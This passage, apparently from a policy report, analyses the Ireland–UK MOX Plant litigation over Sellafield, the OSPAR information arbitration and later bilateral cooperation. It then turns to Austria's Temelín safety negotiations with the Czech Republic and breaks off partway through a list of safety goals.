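Ireland argued that the precautionary principle required Britain to show that the plant would do no harm, and that the principle should also inform how the judges assessed urgency. If Ireland was right, gaps in the evidence would count against Britain. Britain answered that Ireland had given no proof of serious harm and that the principle did not apply to these facts.

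The order records both arguments but rules on neither, so the judges' views on precaution have to be taken from their individual opinions. Rüdiger Wolfrum, the German judge, accepted much of Ireland's theory. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* (2001), he wrote that the one agreed consequence of the precautionary principle was to reverse the burden of proof, so that a state wanting to carry on an activity must prove it harmless. He thought lawyers were still debating whether the principle had become customary law. Even if it had, he would not have let Ireland use it to obtain an interim order. The judges would have had to assess how radioactive the Irish Sea already was and what the plant would add, and that was a question for the arbitrators. If invoking the principle were enough, any state with a plausible fear could obtain an automatic halt, however much it harmed the other side.

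Alberto Székely, a Mexican lawyer, drew the opposite conclusion. Ireland had appointed him to the bench for this case, as a party may do when no judge has its nationality. He thought ITLOS should have applied precaution and suspended the commissioning, because Ireland's evidence had not persuaded it and it had no proper support for Britain's. Székely (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely*, objected that his colleagues had instead given Britain the benefit of the doubt without any basis in law or science.

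Székely's best evidence was the 1993 environmental statement, which he called empty and superficial. He wrote that the plant's own developer had prepared it and that it contained no specific assessment of discharges, transport or effects on the sea. Because the developer admitted no possible impacts, it proposed no measures against them. Székely also complained that ITLOS had looked at the MOX plant in isolation from the rest of Sellafield, which had a record of accidents and whose safety culture British inspectors had criticised.

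But he went too far in writing that Britain had produced no evidence for its claim that the risk was tiny. The judges had the Environment Agency's estimate. Anderson (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, also listed a study for the European Commission and a favourable formal opinion that the Commission had issued after independent experts reviewed the plant. A judge could find this evidence weak or incomplete, but Britain was not asking the judges to accept its claim without any.

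Tullio Treves, an Italian judge, took a narrower view in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* (2001). He suggested that the scientific evidence did not deal closely enough with the few months in question to support a real discussion of whether the plant might significantly raise radioactivity in that time. On this view, precaution can help a state whose evidence of a link between an activity and a danger is inconclusive, but the state must first produce substantial evidence about that link and that period.

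Seven other judges acknowledged that ITLOS might have been expected to do more. They noted in the *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus* (2001) that the two governments disagreed about almost all the science. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, ITLOS had responded to scientific uncertainty by restraining catches while Australia, New Zealand and Japan argued over a Japanese fishing programme. A similar order here would have kept the MOX plant shut. The seven judges still supported the refusal, partly because Britain had given assurances about transport and said it could reverse the commissioning.

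Wolfrum thought the tuna cases were different because all three governments had agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history, while Ireland and Britain did not agree on any comparable danger. This distinction is persuasive up to a point, but it makes precaution least useful to an exposed state when the source state denies that there is any danger, as Britain did.

The MOX order is therefore poor authority for shifting the burden of proof, and later case law also went against Ireland's argument. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but held that the approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

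### The order that nobody had requested

ITLOS can make a different order from the one a party requests, and it did so here. It unanimously ordered both governments to consult at once to exchange further information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor those effects and the risks, and devise measures against pollution "as appropriate". Each had to report by 17 December. ITLOS based the order on the duty to cooperate, which it called a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution under the Convention and general international law. It added that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to share information about risks.

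Székely thought it contradictory for ITLOS to treat the start-up as not urgent yet require the governments to report three days before it. He concluded that Britain now had to hear Ireland's views while it could still change its mind. The order's wording gives this some support, but ITLOS did not make the start-up depend on the result of the talks.

Treves offered a way to reconcile the two parts of the order. Ireland claimed a right to a sea free of new radioactive pollution, as well as rights to information and cooperation. ITLOS evidently found no urgent threat to the first right but thought the others needed immediate protection. Treves suggested that complying with the duties to inform and cooperate also helps a state to show due diligence. On this view, cooperation is part of the care a state owes its neighbour while it runs a hazardous plant, even if the neighbour cannot yet prove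 damage.

The vote for the order was unanimous, but Anderson would have preferred to order nothing and only encourage the two governments to keep in closer contact. He pointed out that the Convention's article on semi-enclosed seas, on which Ireland relied, is weakly worded. Under it, coastal states "shall endeavour" to coordinate their policies, and they may do so through regional organisations. European bodies already coordinated radiation monitoring and pollution control in the Irish Sea. Székely had wanted a suspension and voted for the order only to save the measures on cooperation.

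The seven judges gave the most practical reason for the order. They had found almost no cooperation between the two governments on the plant's environmental effects, and they hoped consultations would produce a common understanding of the science. Wolfrum attached more significance to the order. In his view, the duty to cooperate balances state sovereignty by requiring governments to consider the interests of others. An exposed state can cite the order as support for that duty, but not for a right to delay an activity until the talks succeed.

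Campaigners overstated the ruling. The day after it, Greenpeace's *United Nations tribunal judgement should stop UK plutonium MOX plant* (2001) presented the ruling as pressure on Britain to stop the plant, but Britain went ahead with the plant anyway.

### The arbitrators hear the case in June 2003

The five arbitrators took office in February 2002, with Mensah as president. Ireland had by then widened its claim to cover everything that followed from running the MOX plant, including extra work at THORP, which answered the criticism that the new plant had little effect by itself. The arbitrators accepted the amendment. Hearings opened at the Peace Palace in The Hague on 10 June 2003.

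On 15 May, the European Commission told the European Parliament that it was considering legal action in connection with the case. The arbitrators learned of this on 5 June, five days before the hearing. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Case Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order* (2003), Mensah announced on 13 June that the arbitrators would suspend the main case.

The arbitrators agreed with ITLOS that they had prima facie jurisdiction. But they wanted to resolve any substantial doubts about it before hearing full argument on whether Britain had broken the law, and the European Court of Justice might decide that it alone could hear the dispute. Neither Ireland nor Britain argued that the European Court had exclusive authority over the whole Convention, but both accepted that, if it did, article 282 would end the arbitration. The arbitrators did not want to issue a binding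 decision that the European Court might contradict, so they postponed the case, initially until December at the latest.

On 16 June, Ireland asked for interim protection during the delay. It no longer asked for the plant to close. It made three groups of requests instead:

- **Discharges.** Britain should allow no liquid waste from the MOX plant into the Irish Sea, and should hold the plant's releases to the air and all of THORP's discharges to their 2002 levels.
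- **Cooperation.** Britain should consult Ireland on proposals for new work at either plant, report daily on the route of ships carrying radioactive material, and supply monthly discharge figures, accident reports, safety studies and its reviews of the terrorist threat since September 2001.
- **Assessment.** Britain should do nothing that would undermine an environmental assessment that the arbitrators might later order.

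The tribunal refused the first and third groups of measures Ireland requested. On assessment, it thought it was too early to deal with a central issue in the main case, and it found that Ireland's wording did not make clear what Britain would have to do.

The refusal on discharges is the more revealing, because the short period that had counted against Ireland in 2001 no longer applied. The arbitrators could protect the sea until their final decision, which they recognised was now further away, and they had much more written evidence than ITLOS had received. They still found that Ireland had not shown serious harm. Ireland had to justify the order it requested, and precaution did not remove that burden. Its attorney general, by then Rory Brady, had conceded at the opening that the level of the MOX plant's discharges was "not of a significant magnitude".

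Ireland could still point to discharges from THORP. Britain responded with another assurance that there were no current proposals for new reprocessing contracts at THORP, and that it would invite Ireland to take part in consultations before authorising further reprocessing there. The arbitrators found no clear sign of extra discharges from THORP because of the MOX plant. Britain gave up little, since it had no such plans at the time, but the assurance removed the most promising part of Ireland's argument. It also gave Ireland a recorded promise of consultation, which it had not had in 2001.

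Britain had warned that some of the measures Ireland proposed would in effect close the MOX plant for at least several months. Even a limit on very small discharges could therefore place a heavy burden on the state operating a plant, if the plant could not run without releasing them. The arbitrators did not need to weigh that burden against Ireland's fears, because Ireland had not shown an urgent and serious risk of irreparable harm to its rights.

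Ireland did a little better on cooperation. The arbitrators kept the 2001 order in force and found that the governments were cooperating more than before, though not always as promptly or effectively as they could have. Too many agencies were involved, without a secure arrangement between the governments to coordinate them. The arbitrators recommended that the two sides set up such an arrangement and review the whole system for notification and cooperation, as Britain had offered to do. They made no new order but required further progress reports.

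### How European law ended the case

The Commission did sue Ireland, and in November 2003 the arbitrators extended the suspension until the European Court of Justice had ruled. Britain supported the Commission in that case, and Sweden supported Ireland. On 30 May 2006, the Court held in *Commission v Ireland* (C-459/03) that Ireland had broken European law by starting the arbitration.

The central rule was article 292 of the European Community treaty, in which member states promised not to submit a dispute about "the interpretation or application of this Treaty" to any procedure outside it. Wolfrum had quoted this rule in 2001 and seen no difficulty, because he thought a dispute about the law of the sea concerned a different treaty.

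The European Court disagreed because the European Community had joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea alongside its member states. When the Community joins an agreement, the provisions that fall within its powers become part of Community law. On joining the Convention, the Community had declared that its powers over marine pollution extended to provisions that affected existing Community rules. The Court found that such rules already covered most of the subjects of Ireland's complaint, including environmental impact assessment. Ireland was therefore asking the arbitrators to interpret Community law in a dispute with another member state, which only the European Court could do.

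Ireland had also cited European directives in its pleadings, some of them made under the Euratom treaty. It argued that this was only to help the arbitrators understand the Convention's general terms. The Court held that Ireland had asked the arbitrators to rule on whether Britain had complied with the directives, which was also a breach. It also held that Ireland should have informed and consulted the Community's institutions before going to arbitration, because member states owe them a duty of loyal cooperation.

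The European Court found support for this result in article 282 of the Convention, which gives precedence to another binding procedure that the parties have agreed on. The British objection that ITLOS had rejected in 2001 thus succeeded in the European Court five years later. The judges ruled only on where Ireland could bring its complaint, so they did not need to decide whether the MOX plant polluted the Irish Sea or whether the 1993 assessment was adequate.

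Ireland could still have sued Britain in the European Court after first taking the matter to the Commission, but it did not. The Commission had given a favourable opinion on the plant, which would have made that first step awkward.

The remaining steps were formal. In November 2006 Britain told the arbitrators that it and Ireland had continued to improve their cooperation on nuclear energy and radiation protection, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom), Order N° 5* (2007). Ireland questioned whether the two governments still needed to submit reports, and in January 2007 the arbitrators suspended the requirement. Ireland withdrew its claim on 15 February. After an exchange of letters about costs, the arbitrators closed the case on 6 June 2008. Each government had to pay its own lawyers and half of the tribunal's expenses, according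 to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom), Order N° 6* (2008).

Because Ireland withdrew its case, no tribunal ruled on its main accusations that Britain had failed to assess the plant properly, had taken too little care against pollution and terrorism, and had broken its duty to cooperate before October 2001.

### Could Ireland bring such a case today?

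Britain left the European Union on 31 January 2020, and most EU law ceased to apply to it at the end of that year. This removed the main obstacle Ireland met in 2006, the EU's ban on outside procedures. That ban, now in article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, protects the European Court's authority over disputes between member states. Ireland can no longer sue Britain under the EU's procedure for such disputes, so a new arbitration over Britain's present conduct would not bypass that procedure. Both countries remain parties to the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

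Ireland is still an EU member, however, and the EU is a party to the Convention, so Ireland would have to respect its duty of loyal cooperation. In practice, this means consulting the Commission before suing. The Commission might object if Ireland took a position on matters within the EU's powers or asked arbitrators to interpret EU rules. The European Court has not ruled on these limits in a case between Ireland and Britain since Brexit.

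Even after Brexit, Ireland would still have to show urgency and a real prospect of serious harm or irreparable damage to its rights to halt a plant before judgment. It failed to show this in 2003, even though the arbitrators could look beyond the first few weeks of operation.

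## What information and access did Ireland win?

While Ireland was trying to stop the MOX plant, it brought a separate case to see the economic reports behind Britain's approval. It lost, but the arbitrators strengthened the legal right Ireland had relied on to request the information. Most of what Ireland learned about Sellafield came through agreements with Britain, and it got the most detailed information after withdrawing its main claim.

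### Two reports with the figures removed

Euratom law allowed a government to approve a new activity that exposes people to radiation only if the benefits justified the harm to health. In October 1998 Britain's Environment Agency published a draft decision on the MOX plant. The agency found that radiation doses from the plant's discharges would be negligible and that the overall effect on safety, waste and the environment was "broadly neutral". The decision therefore depended on the economic case, which the agency found compelling.

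The agency had hired PA Consulting Group to test BNFL's business case for the plant. PA wrote a full report for officials and a public version, which appeared in December 1997. The public version left out anything that might help competitors, reveal the economics of the business to customers, breach contracts or disclose the location and movement of plutonium. BNFL revised its case after discovering in 1999 that someone had falsified measurements of fuel pellets at its MOX demonstration facility. In 2001 ministers hired another firm, Arthur D. Little, to review the revised case. BNFL objected to the firm's proposed public version, and ministers made the final decision on what to remove.

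The arbitrators' award, in the United Nations' *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2003), lists 14 categories of missing information. These include the plant's capacity and the time needed to reach it, expected sales, firm contracts, the price of the fuel, the number of employees, the plant's lifespan and the likely number of shipments. Ireland wanted this information to judge for itself whether the plant was justified.

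Ireland had taken part in Britain's public consultations since 1997. It asked for the full PA report in July 1999 and again in May 2000, this time under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, the 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic. Britain refused to release commercially confidential information in October 2000. Ireland began the arbitration on 15 June 2001, four months before its case under the law of the sea, and later added the Arthur D. Little report to its claim.

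In June 1999, before the arbitration began, British ministers published a new version of the PA report with some of the missing passages restored, after representations from Ireland and others. The arbitration led to no further publication.

### The award of 2 July 2003

Article 9 requires states to ensure that their authorities make certain information available within two months to anyone who makes a reasonable request. The person asking does not have to prove an interest. A state may refuse on several grounds, including commercial confidentiality, but must give its reasons.

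Ireland appointed Gavan Griffith, an Australian barrister, to the tribunal, and Britain appointed Lord Mustill, a retired British judge. They chose Michael Reisman, an American law professor, as chairman. The three arbitrators divided differently on the two main questions:

| Question | Answer | Arbitrators in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tribunal lack jurisdiction, or was Ireland's claim inadmissible? | No | All three |
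| Did Britain have to make the information available, rather than only set up a domestic system for requests? | Yes | Griffith and Mustill |
| Did the missing passages count as "information" under Article 9(2)? | No | Reisman and Mustill |
| Could Britain withhold them as commercially confidential? | Not decided | None |
| Who should pay? | Each side its own costs and half the tribunal's | All three |

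Britain argued that it had met its obligation by passing regulations on access to environmental information, and that Ireland should challenge any refusal through the British system. Griffith and Mustill disagreed because Article 9 says that states "shall ensure" disclosure. They read this as an obligation of result, which means a state remains answerable to the other parties if its officials wrongly withhold information.

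Reisman thought the treaty left individual requests to national authorities and courts. He pointed out that an international arbitration could not meet the two-month deadline for an answer, and this one took two years. But on his reading, an exposed state could go to an international tribunal only to challenge the adequacy of the domestic system. If officials misapplied a sound system, the exposed state would have to rely on the source state's own courts. The majority's ruling avoids this problem, and other parties to the treaty can cite it. The ruling did not help Ireland, because the tribunal then decided that the missing passages were not the kind of information the treaty covers.

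### Why the economic case fell outside the treaty

Article 9(2) covers information about the state of the sea, steps states take under the convention, and activities or measures "adversely affecting or likely to affect" the sea. Ireland relied mainly on the words about harmful activities. It argued that making MOX fuel would affect the Irish Sea, and that the plant would discharge nothing without the report that helped to justify the plant. Britain replied that the relevant activity was the discharge of radioactive material, and that much of the plant's business was unrelated to the sea.

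Reisman and Mustill agreed that the link was too remote. They said Ireland's theory would cover anything that helped an activity to happen, and that the treaty was not a general freedom of information law. They considered sales forecasts and staff numbers plainly not information on the state of the sea. They also held that Ireland had not shown that the plant was likely to harm the sea.

Griffith objected that only the first part of Article 9(2) refers to the state of the sea, so the majority had no basis in the text for applying that condition to the rest. He also thought that the OSPAR Convention's precautionary principle required Britain to prove there would be no harm. The majority did not discuss this. Griffith added that neither side had fully argued the question of harm, because both had concentrated on whether the reports were closely enough connected to the plant's discharges.

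His best argument was that Britain had to weigh the plant's benefits against its harm, and the purpose of the consultants' reports was to supply the figures for the benefits. If a government discloses only the environmental side, outsiders cannot check whether it weighed the two properly. This argument is more persuasive than Ireland's claim that the reports had caused the discharges, because it would not extend to every document that helped the plant get built. It also fits the agency's reasoning, since the agency had found the other effects neutral and based its decision on the economics.

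Even if Griffith had persuaded a colleague, Ireland would not automatically have received the reports. The tribunal would have held another hearing on commercial confidentiality, an exception that typically protects information such as prices and contracts.

Ireland also brought its case slightly too early. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, on public access to environmental information, expressly covers economic analyses used in environmental decisions. It was in force by the time of the hearing, but neither Ireland nor Britain had ratified it, and the majority refused to apply it. A new European directive with a similar definition took effect in February 2003, between the hearing and the award. Griffith thought the directive supported Ireland's reading, although he regretted that the parties had not had a chance to address it. Britain ratified the Aarhus Convention in 2005 and Ireland did so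 in 2012. A similar request today would be much more likely to meet the definition of environmental information, and any dispute would probably be about confidentiality.

### What Ireland's lawyers could read

In October 2002 the tribunal allowed Ireland's independent lawyers to read the full reports, including the missing passages, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They had to sign confidentiality undertakings and could not copy the reports. They could take notes, but had to hand them in for destruction after the hearing.

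Ireland also requested access for Rory Brady, its attorney general, and Gordon MacKerron, its expert witness on the plant's economics. It dropped the request for Brady before the hearing opened, and the tribunal declined to admit MacKerron for the time being. The lawyers could use the figures in closed session but could not discuss them with the government they represented or with its expert. The procedure protected BNFL's secrets while the tribunal heard the case, but it did not help Ireland make policy. The same limit would matter just as much to a government seeking access to a foreign company's AI models.

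### Arrangements made during the litigation

Ireland did better when it asked for regular contact than when it asked for particular documents. The December 2001 order required the two governments to exchange information about the MOX plant. That month Peter Hain, a British minister, told parliament that the order was binding and that Britain would comply fully (Hansard (2001)). In June 2003 the arbitrators in the law of the sea case recommended a more secure arrangement for cooperation between the governments.

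In December 2004 the Irish government announced arrangements with Britain that included an agreement on early notification of nuclear accidents and incidents, and access to data from Britain's radiation monitoring network. The Irish police and staff from the Radiological Protection Institute of Ireland, then the country's radiation regulator, could visit Sellafield. Officials and regulators from the two countries also began to meet regularly in a contact group.

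The litigation probably contributed to these arrangements. Britain was under a binding order to cooperate and had to report its progress to the arbitrators, and the arrangements addressed the weaknesses in coordination that the arbitrators had identified. But Ireland had been raising concerns about Sellafield with Britain long before it sued, and Britain had its own reasons to reassure a close neighbour after the attacks of September 2001. Britain could also agree to notification and visits without giving up control of the site.

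The access soon gave Ireland useful information. In May 2005 a committee of the Oireachtas (2005), Ireland's parliament, heard evidence about a visit to Sellafield and its tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste. Information provided during the visit indicated that the worst accident the visitors considered reasonably foreseeable could contaminate food in Ireland enough to require action by the Irish authorities. The committee also heard that Britain had reassessed the terrorist threat but had not shared the results. Two years earlier, Ireland had asked the arbitrators for Britain's reviews of that threat, so it had failed to get this information through either the litigation or the new contacts.

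### Ireland's own assessment of Sellafield

Ireland gained the most access after its prime minister wrote to Britain's with concerns about safety and risk assessment at Sellafield. In 2008 the two governments set up a confidential exchange of technical information, according to MerrionStreet's *New report assesses the risks to Ireland from incidents at Sellafield* (2012), an Irish government press release. Ireland had withdrawn its claim against Britain in 2007, which may have made Britain more willing to share information, but the press release attributes the exchange to the prime ministers' correspondence and does not mention the litigation.

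Ireland used the exchange to commission a probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers identify events that could release radioactive material, estimate how likely each is and calculate the consequences. The Irish government chose eight independent experts, including nuclear physicists, chemists and engineers. Several came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield poses no health risk to State, says report*.

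The experts made three two-week visits to Sellafield over two years. They examined hundreds of documents, some of which Britain had not previously released, and spoke to staff and managers. The minister responsible, Phil Hogan, told the Oireachtas (2012) that this had enabled them to build reliable and accurate risk models. The experts considered earthquakes, meteorite strikes, aircraft crashes, terrorist attacks, explosions, fires and human error, both at Sellafield and at a nearby store for low-level waste.

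Hogan published a summary on 27 November 2012. The experts concluded that an accident at either site would cause "no observable health effects in Ireland". They found that some severe accidents could still do serious economic damage, because tourists might stay away and foreign customers might refuse Irish seafood and farm products even if the food met safety limits. They also considered the sea breaking into the waste store hundreds of years from now and washing everything out. By then the material would be less radioactive, and even on pessimistic assumptions the increase in radioactivity near the Irish coast would be barely detectable.

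These conclusions were less alarming than Irish public opinion. In a survey of 1,000 people for the Radiological Protection Institute in 2010, 59 per cent thought pollution from Sellafield was a high risk. The assessment also weakened the Irish government's case against Sellafield, which makes it more credible than a study designed to support a lawsuit. Because Ireland had chosen the experts, it no longer had to rely on BNFL's account of the risks, as it had in 1993.

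The Irish government obtained a detailed assessment that it could use, but outsiders cannot check most of the work. The experts advised against publishing the full report because it contained so much security-sensitive information, and Hogan told the Oireachtas (2013) that he would follow this advice.

Ireland also could not ignore an accident just because it had "no observable health effects". *Potential radiological impact on Ireland of postulated severe accidents at Sellafield* (2016), by the Irish Environmental Protection Agency, which had taken over the work of the Radiological Protection Institute, covered the longer-term effects of the worst accidents. In one scenario, people in Ireland would receive twice their average annual dose of radiation, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The authorities would have to impose significant controls on food to avoid long-term harm to health. This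 agrees with the evidence from 2005 and explains why Ireland still needs early warning from Britain even if the likely effects on health are small.

### Technetium-99 and pressure from Norway

The biggest cut in pollution that Ireland wanted from Sellafield in these years concerned technetium-99, a radioactive substance that dissolves easily in seawater and lasts for hundreds of thousands of years. Sellafield had stored liquid waste from reprocessing the fuel of Britain's older reactors. In 1994 BNFL opened a plant to remove plutonium and similar substances from this waste before discharging it, but the process left the technetium in the liquid. Annual discharges of technetium-99 rose from about 6 terabecquerels in 1993 to about 190 in 1995. (A terabecquerel is a million million becquerels.)

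Currents carried the technetium to Norway, where researchers found it in lobsters and seaweed. The doses to people were low, but Norway feared for the reputation of its seafood, and it led the campaign for cuts with support from Ireland and the other Nordic countries. When ministers from the OSPAR states met in Sintra, Portugal, in July 1998, they noted in a joint statement that several governments thought the discharges should stop. Britain promised to address those governments' concerns when it next set limits for Sellafield.

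Britain lowered the annual limit on Sellafield's technetium discharges from 200 to 90 terabecquerels in 2000. In 2003 British ministers asked BNFL to suspend the discharges while it tested a chemical that turns the technetium into a solid that can be stored on land. The test worked, and BNFL adopted the method in 2004. Discharges fell below 10 terabecquerels in 2005, and a limit of 10 applied from 2006.

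Ireland's lawsuits deserve little credit for the cut in technetium discharges. The technetium came from old reprocessing waste, not from the MOX plant, and the campaign against it had begun years before Ireland went to court. The suspension of discharges came in the same year as the hearings in The Hague, when Britain had a reason to appear cooperative, but Norway had been pressing for it without suing. Although the arbitrators in the OSPAR case described the general goals of the Sintra statement as "plainly exhortatory", repeated political pressure produced a large cut in technetium, helped by a treatment that let Sellafield keep operating.

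The same group of countries failed when they asked Britain for something more expensive, an end to the reprocessing of spent fuel. The OSPAR Commission, made up of the treaty's members, adopted decisions in favour of this in 2000 and 2001. Britain abstained, so under the treaty's rules neither decision bound it.

### How the MOX plant ended

The MOX plant eventually closed because it did not work well enough and lost its customers. According to The Independent, it should have made 120 tonnes of fuel a year but made just over 13 tonnes in eight years. That is less than 2 per cent of its planned output. The Cumberland News' *Sellafield’s MOX Plant Cost Taxpayers £2.2bn* (2013) reported that a review released by the British authorities under freedom of information law found very significant gaps in the plant's design and operating capability, and judged it "not fit for purpose".

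The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that had owned the plant since 2005, still hoped for a time to rescue it. In 2010 it agreed with ten Japanese electricity companies that they would buy fuel made from their own plutonium. World Nuclear News' *Japanese firms stick with Sellafield MOX Plant* reported that this agreement and recent improvements in output had given the authority enough confidence to keep the plant open.

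The Fukushima accident in March 2011 ended that plan. Schneider (2011) pointed out in *Closure of Sellafield MOX Plant Announced* that the Japanese companies were the plant's only remaining customers. One of the damaged reactors at Fukushima had been using some MOX fuel. On 3 August 2011 the authority announced that it would close the plant as soon as practical. It wanted to protect British taxpayers from the financial risk created by events in Japan, according to World Nuclear News' *Sellafield MOX plant to close*. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2011) called the decision "a commercial matter which relates to this facility only".

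By then the plant had made about 15 tonnes of fuel at a total cost of £1.4 billion, or more than £90 million a tonne, according to Scientific American's *Plutonium Fuel Supplier Shuts Down in Wake of Fukushima Disaster*. The later headline figure was £2.2 billion. A French plant, Melox, had produced about 1,500 tonnes since 1995, so the technology could work on a commercial scale.

Ireland's litigation played no visible part in the closure. No court had restricted the plant, and the owner's reasons concerned customers and money. But Ireland was right to question the economic case. The figures it could not obtain included the plant's capacity, how long it would take to reach it, and the number of firm contracts, and the plant failed on all three. Publishing them in 2001 might have let outside economists challenge the forecasts before the plant opened. It might not have changed the decision,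 though, because British ministers had the full reports and approved the plant anyway.

### British-Irish cooperation in 2025 and 2026

Sellafield no longer reprocesses fuel. Ireland had feared that MOX production would bring more work to the THORP reprocessing plant, but THORP stopped in 2018, and the older reprocessing plant stopped in 2022. Ireland's main concern now is the waste left on the site and how quickly Britain makes it safe.

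A committee of British MPs found in June 2025 that this work was too slow and that managers kept missing targets. The Irish Times' *'Simply not good enough'* (2025) reports that poor performance, substandard equipment and staff shortages were worsening "intolerable risks" in the most hazardous parts of the site. The MPs also criticised the use of non-disclosure agreements to settle complaints by staff who raised concerns about safety and bullying. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the Irish government needed to "wake up" to the danger. The Irish public learned about these problems at Sellafield from Britain's parliament and press coverage of its work, without relying on a treaty or the confidential contacts between regulators.

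Those contacts have mattered more to Ireland since Britain left Euratom along with the European Union, because new British plans to dispose of radioactive waste no longer go to the European Commission for review. Article 37 of the Euratom treaty required Britain to send the Commission data on any such plan, so that the Commission could assess the danger to other member states. Britain did this for the MOX plant in 1996, and six months later the Commission concluded that the effect on Ireland would be negligible.

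In July 2026 *About Sellafield*, from Ireland's EPA, stated that the agency took the risks seriously and continued to engage with British regulators to stay up to date on the site. The agency also does its own monitoring of radioactivity in the Irish Sea, so it can check part of what Britain reports. Britain still decides how fast to empty the old waste stores and how much to spend on the work.

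## How did Austria get safety commitments over Temelín, and were they kept?

Austria could delay Czech entry into the European Union, and it used that power to obtain safety commitments on Temelín in 2000 and 2001. The Czech Republic largely kept its promises to share information and hold talks. But in June 2007 Austria told the Czech government that it had not met the agreed safety goals for the plant itself. The Czech government replied that it had, and Austria had no court in which to settle the dispute.

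### A Soviet reactor near an anti-nuclear country

In a November 1978 referendum, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters voted against starting up Zwentendorf, a finished nuclear plant on the Danube. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month, and Zwentendorf never ran.

Czechoslovakia began building Temelín in 1987, about 60 to 80 km from the Austrian border, depending on the source. The plant uses the VVER-1000, a Soviet reactor cooled by pressurised water. Its design differs from the one that exploded at Chernobyl and includes a containment, a thick concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. After communist rule ended, the project shrank from four reactors to two, and the operator, ČEZ, bought fuel and control systems from the American company Westinghouse. The Czech government regarded the American equipment as a safety improvement, while Austrian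 critics considered its combination with a Soviet reactor untried.

The first reactor started up in October 2000, while protesters were blockading the border crossings. Austria was therefore negotiating about a plant that the Czech Republic had already paid for and begun to run.

### Austria's vote on Czech membership

The Czech Republic was negotiating its EU membership in chapters, each covering one area of policy. All 15 existing members had to agree before a chapter could close, and each had to ratify the final treaty. Austria could therefore hold up the energy chapter or refuse to ratify the treaty.

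Some Austrians wanted to use this power to shut the plant. A text printed by the Austrian Parliament called for a constitutional law to show Prague that Austria insisted on closure. Its supporters argued that European states often threatened vetoes to protect national interests, and they cited an opinion from the University of Linz that international law allowed such a threat. In January 2002 the Freedom Party, the junior partner in government, organised a petition to make closure a condition of Czech entry, and more than 900,000 people signed it.

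The chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, sought safety commitments rather than veto the Czech Republic's entry to the EU. A veto would not have shut the reactor, and it would have set Austria against other members that wanted enlargement, so the threat was useful to him only as long as he did not have to carry it out.

### The Melk Protocol

Schüssel and the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, reached their first agreement at Melk on 12 December 2000. RFE/RL (2000) reported that they talked for nearly seven hours, with the EU's enlargement commissioner, Günter Verheugen, mediating. The Commission was running the accession talks, so it had its own reasons to want the dispute settled.

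The Czech Republic promised to involve Austria in reviews of certain safety issues and to carry out an environmental impact assessment with Austrian input, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected*. It also agreed to an early-warning system and a hotline, and agreed not to begin commercial operation until the reviews were complete. In return, Austria agreed to prevent further border blockades.

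The promise about commercial operation gave Austria less than it might seem to, because a reactor already runs and produces electricity during the long tests that come before commercial operation. These tests continued throughout the talks, apart from shutdowns for technical faults, so the experts were reviewing the reactor while it ran. By around the end of 2001, the Czech regulator had let ČEZ raise the first reactor's output from 75 to 90 per cent, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and ČEZ planned a further 18 months of trial operation from March.

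The impact assessment had a similar weakness, because the first reactor was already running. The study could lead to extra safeguards, but a negative finding would have meant writing off the whole investment. Austrian supporters of a veto suspected that the procedure was a deception from the start. They offered no proof, but they had reason to doubt that the study could change the main decision.

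The Czech government set up a commission for the assessment in January 2001. It disbanded the commission in April 2007 as no longer relevant, according to its own *The Government has not terminated the Melk Process*.

### Twenty-nine safety issues

The Melk agreement also provided for expert talks between Austria, the Czech Republic and the Commission. Austrian experts set out their concerns in Vienna on 2 February 2001. Czech experts answered them at a research centre in Řež later that month, and in Prague and at the plant in March. The three sides met in Brussels in May to look for solutions. Meanwhile, a 13-person IAEA team spent three weeks reviewing how the operator ran the plant.

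The Commission's experts counted 29 issues and sorted them by outcome in their *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation*:

| Outcome | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 9 | Gas pipelines near the plant |
| Left to regular meetings between the two countries | 10 | Whether equipment would survive an earthquake |
| Narrowed, but needing further review | 10 | Steam pipes and relief valves |

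The issue of the gas pipelines, for example, was closed with a detailed explanation to Austria and only a possible change to the plant. Three large pipelines pass about 900 metres from the plant, and Austria feared that gas from a rupture could enter the buildings through the ventilation. Czech experts had calculated that a gas cloud would not reach the site and that the buildings could withstand an explosion and fire. They also pointed to extra isolation valves on the pipelines, which would limit how much gas escaped. They agreed to consider installing more gas detectors, although they thought these unnecessary.

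The Commission's experts concluded that the Czech Republic and Austria had fully and satisfactorily implemented this part of the Melk Protocol. But the experts' task was to help the two sides talk, and they did not evaluate the reactor's safety themselves. Their conclusion is evidence that the promised talks took place, but it does not resolve Austria's remaining technical objections.

### The Brussels agreement

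When the expert talks ended, Austria could still block the closing of the energy chapter in the Czech Republic's EU accession negotiations. Czech Prime Minister Zeman and Austrian Chancellor Schüssel met in Brussels on 29 November 2001. Austria agreed to close the chapter, and the Czech side accepted seven safety demands in return. The Czech side also got a say over possible border blockades.

FAOLEX's *Agreement between Austria and the Czech Republic* (2001), an entry in the legal database of the UN's food agency, lists the chapters of the new text. They cover a hotline, an early-warning system, an energy partnership, safety, the impact assessment, commercial operation, the free movement of goods, and EU enlargement. The seven safety goals are in the first of two annexes:

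- protection against bursts in the steam and feedwater pipes;
- proof that the steam safety and relief valves work;
- the strength of the reactor vessel;
- inspection of the main cooling circuit for cracks;
- proof that safety equipment would work in accident conditions;
- the earthquake risk at the site;
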